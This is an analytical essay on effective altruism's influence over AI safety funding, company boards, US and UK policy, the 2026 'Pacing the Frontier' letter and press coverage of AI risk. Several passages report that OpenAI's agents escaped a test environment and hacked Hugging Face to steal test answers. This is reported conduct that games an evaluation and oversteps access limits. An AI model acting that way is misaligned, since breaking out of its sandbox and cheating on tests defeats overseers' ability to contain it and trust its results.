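It is harder to establish whether donors discourage criticism, because people who keep quiet leave no record. The best evidence comes from Cremer and Kemp. When they published their attack on the "techno-utopian approach" in December 2021, they said senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose EA funding if they criticised central figures in the movement. They added that they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

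Researchers who depend on the main funder for next year's salary may censor themselves, even if the funder would never punish them for criticism. Effective altruists do sometimes pay for criticism. In 2022 they offered $100,000 in prizes for critiques of their own movement, and Coefficient funds Transformer, which published a long complaint about the field's insularity.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that a field should have more funders and depend less on any single one, partly to make room for independent judgment and reduce the risk of groupthink. The paper is about global health, which already has the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and many others. The argument applies more strongly to AI safety, which has far fewer large donors.

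The donors' ties to AI companies raise a separate problem. Campos and Schiff compare safety advocates who are friends with company staff to environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives. They think these ties may make the field's main organisations reluctant to fund anything too hostile to industry leaders.

Redwood Research is an example of the close connections between AI safety researchers, their funders and AI companies. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

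Coefficient and its donors have tried to limit such conflicts. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient will now give the charity any shares it receives from investing in AI companies, to keep its policy work "credibly independent". These steps weaken the motive of personal gain, but a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when their price rises. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI investments. However, nobody has shown that a funder rejected a proposal in order to protect a share price.

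### Do donors only fund people who already agree?

Donors may fund people who already share their worries, in which case the grants don't create those opinions. *Forethought has room for more funding*, an appeal by a research group, supports this view. The group already held its views when it looked for donors, and it explains that it mostly seeks money from "highly-aligned private donors" because its work is so unusual.

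Berger worked at Coefficient for years while doubting that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He says the speed of AI progress changed his mind. His history also counts against the idea that people in the field believe whatever they are paid to believe.

But money can change a debate without changing anyone's mind. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* reports that annual funding for nuclear security research dropped from $50 million to $30 million when the MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest charitable funder, left in 2020. People with decades of experience could no longer find jobs. They presumably still thought nuclear war was dangerous, but fewer of them could make a living by working to prevent it.

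## How much influence do insiders have in AI companies and governments?

Effective altruists have served as directors with the power to fire a chief executive and as analysts who helped draft a president's order. These posts are closer to the decisions themselves than grantmaking is, though grants determine who can afford to study AI risk. What effective altruists achieved in these posts varied a lot, and several of their gains didn't last.

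### Ties to the companies

Google DeepMind has the oldest tie to effective altruism, and probably the weakest. Tallinn invested in DeepMind early and served as a director, but so did investors with no interest in the movement, and Google has owned the company since 2014. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave Karnofsky a board seat, which he held until 2021.

Anthropic has much closer ties to effective altruism. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried's FTX led the next round a year later with about $500 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

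The company also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no shares in Anthropic but can appoint a majority of its directors. All five of the first trustees, named in 2023, were insiders. One was Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another was Matheny, the early poster on Felicifia, who by then headed the think tank RAND. A third, Kanika Bahl, counts as an insider only because her charity, which treats drinking water in poor countries, receives money through GiveWell.

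These people could have packed the board with effective altruists, but the trust's first two appointments were Jay Kreps, who ran a data company, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, far more than the early EA-linked investors did, and FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. Torres's description of Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" fits the company at its founding much better than today's listed company with thousands of employees.

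### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people took this for a coup by effective altruists. VentureBeat reported two months later that all the directors who weren't employees had EA connections.

Two of the three were insiders. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at a Georgetown University institute that it funded. Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The third, Adam D'Angelo, ran the question-and-answer site Quora and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, but that is a business connection, not one of the three ties that make someone an insider.

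The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. A majority against Altman therefore required all four other members, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had no known tie to the movement. Sutskever later testified that he had written a long memo about Altman's conduct and had considered removing him for at least a year. The two movement insiders couldn't have dismissed Altman by themselves, but either one could have kept him in his job by voting for him.

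Their motives are harder to establish. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety procedures. After dismissing Altman, the directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace him and merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, but the request gives the coup theory some support.

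More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors.

### Congress and the White House

In 2023 POLITICO found that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI and biosecurity staff in the offices of all three senators Schumer had chosen to work with him on AI. Some of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies and covers their pay. Congressional offices rarely have their own AI specialist, so a fellow may be the only person in the office who can explain how a model works.

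One Washington researcher told POLITICO that lawmakers had "skipped entirely over" research into whether the risk exists. Berger, of Open Philanthropy, replied that experts disagree about the risk and that his organisation wanted people to weigh the arguments. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank and an ally of the effective altruism movement, pointed out that the movement had started building a policy network almost ten years earlier, when hardly anyone in the capital cared.

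The senators published their plan in May 2024. Their most prominent proposal was to spend $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. They asked committees to consider long-term risks but didn't propose the licences for powerful models that many safety advocates wanted, and Congress passed no licensing law. The fellows may have influenced what senators knew about the subject, but the outcome was closer to what the industry wanted.

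RAND had a more direct effect. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for AI and biosecurity work in 2023 and, according to POLITICO, played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI that October. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. When Biden signed it, Matheny ran RAND and was a trustee of Anthropic, one of the companies the order was likely to cover. VentureBeat reports that he left the trust at the end of that year.

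Biden would probably have issued an executive order on AI even without RAND. His staff had already obtained voluntary safety promises from the leading companies, and much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which were not RAND's subjects. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Beall's company sells AI testing and training to governments, so he has a business reason to take the risk seriously, but the company has taken no philanthropic money.

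Not everyone at RAND agreed with the movement. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, publicly called the philosophical debate about AI a distraction from policy. Even so, the reporting rule is the clearest case of an insider organisation getting its preferred measure into American federal policy. The rule lasted less than 15 months, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

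### Britain's summit and institute

In March 2023 a British government paper on AI dismissed existential risk as "high impact, low probability". By the autumn Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was giving speeches about it, had set up an AI taskforce, and was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety.

Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had received money from EA-linked donors. Krueger, one of its first two researchers, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank supported by Tallinn's fund, presented the prime minister's advisers with a paper on licensing powerful models.

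The two most senior people are harder to classify. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, had invested in Anthropic and written a widely read article about "God-like AI", but neither ties him to effective altruism. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, went to an EA conference in London that June and urged the audience to consider joining the government. A spokesperson said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

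The summit met at Bletchley Park that November and focused on the most advanced models. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, had complained beforehand that this focus distracted from harms AI was already causing. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding. Britain also turned the taskforce into a permanent institute that tests AI models.

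Other people wanted this too. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met Sunak in May. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and several national security officials advised the taskforce. The government also hoped to lead the world in some field, so it had its own reasons to pick a subject no other country had claimed.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had lobbied ministers for years. He doubted their lobbying had improved, and thought ministers were listening because "the world's gotten worse". That is plausible, since ChatGPT had appeared only months before. But once ministers wanted advice, most of the people with proposals ready were insiders. The British case offers the best evidence for the direction claim, because the institute has outlasted Sunak's government. In 2025 his successors renamed it the AI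 Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave work on bias to others.

### The California bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Longterm Wiki's *Encode Justice* lists Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety among the bill's sponsors. The center counts as an insider because it had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy by 2023.

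The bill also had supporters with no tie to the movement. A third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on poverty and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, as did Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. A year later he signed a weaker bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Insiders helped put AI safety on the agenda, but they had to give up much of what they'd asked for.

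Elected politicians have since made the cause their own. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". They could have learned about the hacking from press coverage.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The most detailed recent accusation of insider influence concerns *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. The letter warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

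Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the staff's letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. That October, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The article alleges that effective altruists used the letter, the break-in and a resignation from Anthropic in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its evidence about the letter consists mainly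 of connections between people and organisations. Two of these connections are through the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that supported the letter.

### From the letter to FTX

The first chain runs from the letter to Guidelight, then to Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, then to Longview Philanthropy, and then to Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

Guidelight supported the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports that Guidelight and Encode helped organise it.

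Hedley's link to the movement is also sound. Wang notes that Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. The video of that talk, *Embracing the intellectual challenge of effective altruism*, lists the speaker as Michael Page, which fits Hedley's username, "mhpage". More importantly, he was a director in 2024 and 2025 at Longview, which raises money for the movement's causes. That job makes him an insider. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

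The last link, to Bankman-Fried, makes the chain sound worse but doesn't help show who wrote the letter or why. FTX's fund gave Longview $17.9 million, but the fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview. Bankman-Fried was in prison when the letter appeared.

An insider did help to organise the letter, and the organisers should be open about that. But Hedley had also worked at OpenAI, which explains at least as well why he would be organising AI company employees.

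### From the letter to a "fellow effective altruist"

The second chain runs from Guidelight through its other leader, Steven Adler. Wang says Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist".

Crawford is a leading figure in progress studies, a movement that wants faster scientific and economic progress. Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* treats progress studies and effective altruism as separate movements. In the post *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford asked effective altruists to help him work out why the two sides disagree. He describes humanity as being in a car on the highway of progress, which people who worry about existential risk think is out of control.

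He posted this on the EA Forum, where the jasoncrawford account has made dozens of comments. An account there is therefore poor evidence that someone belongs to the movement, since people also join to argue with it. So the chain of associations through Crawford doesn't show that Adler is an effective altruist.

Wang adds that Adler gave money in April to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic. This shows that Adler and Anthropic wanted some of the same candidates to win. The money went from Adler to the committee, so it can't have bought his opinions. Adler had spent about four years at OpenAI, much of it on safety, and had said publicly that the pace of AI development frightened him, so he didn't need a push from effective altruists to support such a letter.

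### Why a chain doesn't show coordination

Short chains connect almost everyone in a small industry. Suppose each person in AI has 50 professional contacts. If none of these overlapped, three links would reach 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000 people, almost five times the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Real contacts overlap a great deal, so the true number is smaller, but an investigator who can count jobs, donations, grants and forum accounts as links will almost always find a chain.

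The same method links the *Stanford Review* to the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987 and was later a leading donor to the institute, which did more than any other organisation to spread the fear of AI. This chain is accurate and shorter than the one from the letter to FTX, but nobody would conclude from it that the institute coordinates the newspaper's coverage.

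Encode's funding shows how much conclusions about influence depend on which links an investigator chooses. Wang singles out funders such as Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode's own list also includes the Archewell Foundation, set up by Prince Harry and his wife, and the Heising-Simons Foundation, a large family foundation in California. Tallinn's grant makes Encode an insider, but it doesn't show that Tallinn asked for the letter, just as the Archewell grant doesn't show that Prince Harry did. Encode also says it refuses money from companies and from executives at the leading AI developers, though it accepts donations from their ordinary employees.

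Every open letter with a thousand signatures needs organisers, so their existence proves little. Wang claims that a movement planned the campaign and used other people's alarm for its own ends. Evidence for that would include messages setting out such a plan, a grant for this particular letter, or drafts showing that EA organisations dictated the wording. Tracing the organisers of a campaign against AI regulation in the same way would also help. If equally short chains of connections linked them to effective altruism, the chains in the *Stanford Review* would not support Wang's claim.

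The third part of the alleged campaign is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher. He signed the letter in July and quit in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with human survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry and that an EA network helped him with publicity. Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. If he is right on both points, the network publicized a sincere resignation, as most campaign groups would.

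### What the signatories and organisers say

Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also talked to the White House about building tools for pacing AI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he wants the government to control those tools so that decisions go through democratic processes. Two insiders had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so it is hard to see why he would help to write their propaganda.

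Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it led OpenAI to pause some of its training. Companies also have a practical reason to want government help in slowing down together, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals.

On the first day, a user called akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Without anyone from Anthropic, the company with the deepest EA ties, the letter would still have had 601 signatures. Some of those 601 signatories are probably insiders too, but nobody has counted them.

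Anthropic's employees were still much more likely to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a rough tally in which 9.8% of them had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The movement's influence on Anthropic's culture could explain the difference. So could the signatures of Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders, which made it safer for their staff to sign.

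The signatories gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and they would probably have agreed more if they had all been repeating one movement's views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentions jobs, democracy and the environment. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed partly because he fears that a badly designed pause would concentrate power. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, said that having no plan for slowing down would be negligent.

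Some insiders thought the letter too weak. Soares, of MIRI, complained that it was "softpedaling" and objected to its opening, which says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz agrees that the text is deliberately ambiguous but thinks it had to be to get so many signatures. The organisers of the Puerto Rico letter had made a similar trade-off in 2015.

Other critics offer an explanation that doesn't involve effective altruism. The AI Daily Brief collected responses to the letter and found that many accused the leading companies of "pulling up the ladder behind them", or using safety rules to keep out new competitors. That motive, if real, would explain the companies' support without any influence from Guidelight.

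### Where the influence runs out

Insiders have often helped start things they couldn't later control. Like the Salon essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that the people who fear AI have so far only accelerated it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which insiders helped fund, now lead the race that many insiders want to slow.

Effective altruists' influence in Washington depended on officials who wanted their advice. Trump's officials now use the movement's name as an insult, and opponents of strict rules have more money for elections and lobbying. Some people who share the movement's fears, such as Williams, don't want it to lead the opposition to AI companies. Governments abroad remain divided. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions in September 2026, when other AI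 developers backed Amodei's call to slow down.

In November 2023, a director at the Future of Life Institute cornered Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, at a film screening and urged him to restrict the release of open AI models. Lieu was noncommittal and told POLITICO that he wasn't sure AI posed the kinds of threats the institute described. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and said the danger was "no longer theoretical".

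Wang points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign. Such rankings usually combine gifts from a company's political committee and its employees, and donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Lieu said he introduced the bill because an AI model had hacked a company, though his staff may well have started work on it before the hack, perhaps with advice from insiders.

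## Do insiders steer the press and the public, and do other harms lose attention?

Lieu's doubts in November 2023 were surprising, because six months earlier he had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter brought human extinction into the news that year. The organisations behind both had taken money from EA-linked donors.

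### The two texts of 2023

The pause letter came first, in March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote its warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The same passage includes questions about whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over all the jobs, so the letter covered more ordinary harms too.

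The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May, a single 22-word sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* counted over 350 researchers, ethicists, engineers and executives among the signatories. Hendrycks, the center's director, said he hadn't wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". CJR's *Q&A* (2023) adds that the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Signing committed people to very little, which may be why Lieu could sign in May and hesitate in November.

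Both organisers count as insiders because Open Philanthropy had given them money, though the Future of Life Institute's main source of funding at the time was Buterin's cryptocurrency.

Most of the famous signatories weren't insiders in any strong sense. Bareis and colleagues name six notable people who signed one or both texts: Hinton, Bengio, Bostrom, Altman, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Only Bostrom, whose Oxford institute depended partly on EA money, had a close tie to the movement. Counting grants to a signatory's organisation would raise the number to three of the six by adding Bengio and Altman, because Open Philanthropy gave a grant to Bengio's Montreal institute and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. These six are celebrities rather than a representative sample, so the share among all signatories might be different.

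Journalists focused on the executives. CNN (2023) opened its media newsletter with "Human extinction", told readers that "top industry leaders" were sounding the alarm, and named Altman and Hassabis. A warning from people selling a product is bigger news than the same warning from a San Francisco nonprofit, and the center seems to have understood this when it collected the signatures.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that earlier official lists of AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. ChatGPT had also appeared between the 2021 list and the speech, so the change can't be attributed to the statement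 alone. But von der Leyen could have expressed concern about AI in many ways, and she chose a sentence that an EA-funded nonprofit had published less than four months earlier. Her choice is good evidence that insiders influenced the framing of the debate.

Other researchers immediately disputed that framing. In MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argue that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI, not from AI directly. They think the best protection is to build research communities that deal with better-understood risks.

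Bareis and colleagues go further and blame longtermists for much of the alarm, but they define the group too loosely. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps fund the campaign against strict AI regulation.

### How often extinction makes the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the largest relevant study, finds that extinction does not dominate press coverage of AI's dangers. This is evidence against the claim that insiders control the press. Allaham and his colleagues collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that described at least one harm, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms into categories.

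| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

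An article could count in several rows. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, or fewer than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers had obtained. Societal harms appeared seven times as often. The case that environmental harms are neglected is stronger, since existential risk appeared almost four times as often.

The classification was rough, since Allaham and colleagues kept categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had found, and dropped the rest. If it missed 30% of the existential articles and wrongly included none, the true share would be about 10%, still far below the top two rows. A bigger problem is that they could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so they probably missed much of the press that politicians read. They also weighted every article equally, though a front-page story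 about extinction reaches more people than a short item about chatbots in schools. Their sample ends almost two years before AI agents hacked outside companies in 2026.

Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones, which doesn't fit the idea of a left-leaning movement working through friendly newspapers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that right-wing and left-wing outlets in the United States also meant different things by unsafe AI. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control, while left-wing ones wrote about chatbots whose "crude guardrails" users could easily break. This finding rests on examples rather than a count.

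### Why American coverage is gloomy

Coverage became more alarming after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), analysed 5,846 articles from 18 news sites. The share with language about danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Warnings and references to unspecified "AI risks" became much more common. But the launch and the two texts came within six months of each other, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The percentages also cover any kind of danger, from fraud to extinction.

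American newspapers may simply be gloomy about everything. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) tested this explanation on articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two AI models to state the moral of each article in a sentence. Morals about scepticism, risk and greed were unusually common in North America, while those about progress and cooperation were more common elsewhere.

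They then compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other subjects. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%.

North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative the articles were. This adjustment probably goes too far, since an article about the dangers of AI is negative partly because of its subject. The comparison with other news avoids this problem, so it is better evidence. Any influence effective altruists had on American coverage was on a press that was already much more negative than the others in the study.

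These results also weaken Sacks's argument from a poll in which Chinese people were far more enthusiastic about AI than Americans were. People in the two countries read very different news about almost everything, and China's government controls its press.

### Who gets quoted

The press quotes companies far more than any campaign group. A Tech Policy Press analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Reporters usually treated industry employees as experts on what a system could do, and cast academics and nonprofit leaders as sceptics.

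This pattern is older than ChatGPT. In 2018, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that a third of British articles on AI relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics (*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from several studies that AI coverage is generally positive and led by industry.

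These counts don't rule out influence by insiders, because some industry sources are insiders. An article that quotes Dario Amodei on extinction would count as industry-led. But most of the people quoted work for companies trying to sell AI, and they take far more press coverage away from researchers who study discrimination than effective altruists do.

### Paying for journalists and videos

Effective altruists pay for some journalism. The best-known programme is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient Giving. It trains early-career reporters in how AI works and supports them while they report for newsrooms, which have included *Time* and NBC News. It also publishes Transformer.

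The center says its donors have no say over what its journalists write. Editors at the host newsrooms choose and edit the stories, and some outlets mention the funding in the reporter's biography. These safeguards should prevent a donor from blocking a story or dictating a headline.

Critics such as those in the Washington Examiner object to the donors' choice of subject. A donor who pays for a reporter to cover AI will probably get more stories about AI, even if nobody discusses individual articles with the reporter. The training matters too, because young journalists may learn there which experts to call. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes a related and fair complaint about disclosure. It found that articles about AI doom rarely mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn or Bankman-Fried, who had funded many of the groups journalists quoted.

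The fellows' effect on coverage is probably small so far, because a few dozen people can write only a tiny fraction of the articles about AI, although a story in *Time* has more influence than most. Comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would show whether the fellows write more about extinction. Technology companies also fund newsrooms. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft promised up to $10 million to help American local newspapers use AI.

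Videos have fewer safeguards against donor influence, because the person a donor pays often also writes and edits the video. Open Philanthropy has funded Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that explains AI risk with cartoons, and the Future of Life Institute pays independent creators to make videos on the subject. 80,000 Hours runs its own channel, AI in Context, whose 2025 film about a scenario in which AI kills everyone drew millions of views.

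A large audience may consist mostly of people who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 participants' answers from before and after an event at Harvard. Beforehand, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. The event seems to have strengthened the views of people who came because they were already worried. If videos attract the same kind of audience, view counts are a poor measure of how many people they persuade.

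### What the public thinks

Many people say they are worried, though the figures depend heavily on the question. In September 2026, the Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, so one person might use it for a 2% chance, because the outcome would be so terrible, and another for a 30% chance.

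In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned the poll. The sentence is easy to agree with, since it requires nothing of the respondent and doesn't specify what else should become less of a priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Effective altruists recruit at universities like Harvard, so if their recruitment were the main source of the worry, one would expect more agreement there than among voters in general.

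Older polls suggest that the letters didn't create the fear. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the figure was 55%. Hawking and Musk had issued their warnings before the 2015 poll, and films about killer robots had been popular for decades.

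Few of these people could have been knowingly deferring to effective altruists. In 2022 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 American adults and estimated that 6.7% had heard of effective altruism and 2.6% could show that they knew what it was. More people must have heard of it since, because of Bankman-Fried's fraud and Trump's attacks. The survey counts against the claim that the public worries because it trusts the movement, but not against indirect influence through journalists and company heads, since people can pick up an idea without knowing where it came from.

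### Chatbots, company heads and a break-in

One way to choose between the possible causes is to look at timing. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, as chatbots arrived. It was about the same two years later, although Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025.

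That is some evidence against the view that donors' money drives public opinion, but Pew's question covers job losses and cheating as well as extinction, and grants may take years to have an effect. The jump also came in the months when the two texts appeared and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of its technology. Hundreds of millions of people were using a chatbot while some of the most famous people in the field were warning them about its successors, and each of these probably made the other more alarming.

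The warnings from company heads are the hardest cause to separate from the movement. Altman and Hassabis aren't effective altruists, but in 2023 they signed a statement that insiders had written. They had their own reasons. Both had talked about the risk for years, and critics suspect that a company benefits when people think its product is powerful enough to end the world. Without the Center for AI Safety, they would probably have given similar warnings in interviews, though perhaps not in a single sentence that politicians could repeat.

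By the time of the Politico poll, people also had a real incident to worry about, the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Effective altruists had long warned that an AI might break rules to reach a goal, and this one had broken in to cheat on a test. People didn't need a fellowship or a funded video to find this disturbing. But many probably needed someone to explain why a break-in at a website might lead to extinction, and insiders had an explanation ready.

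The poll can't show how much the break-in mattered, because it also followed the September call for a slowdown and the start of the administration's campaign against effective altruism. Forlini writes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since that campaign began, so Trump's officials may have publicised the fear they were mocking. Pollsters would have had to ask the same question in June, August and late September to separate these causes.

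### The distraction argument

Many critics think any attention to extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Nature* argued this in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) restates the argument, drawing on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. On this view, talk of a superintelligent takeover distracts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few companies are accumulating.

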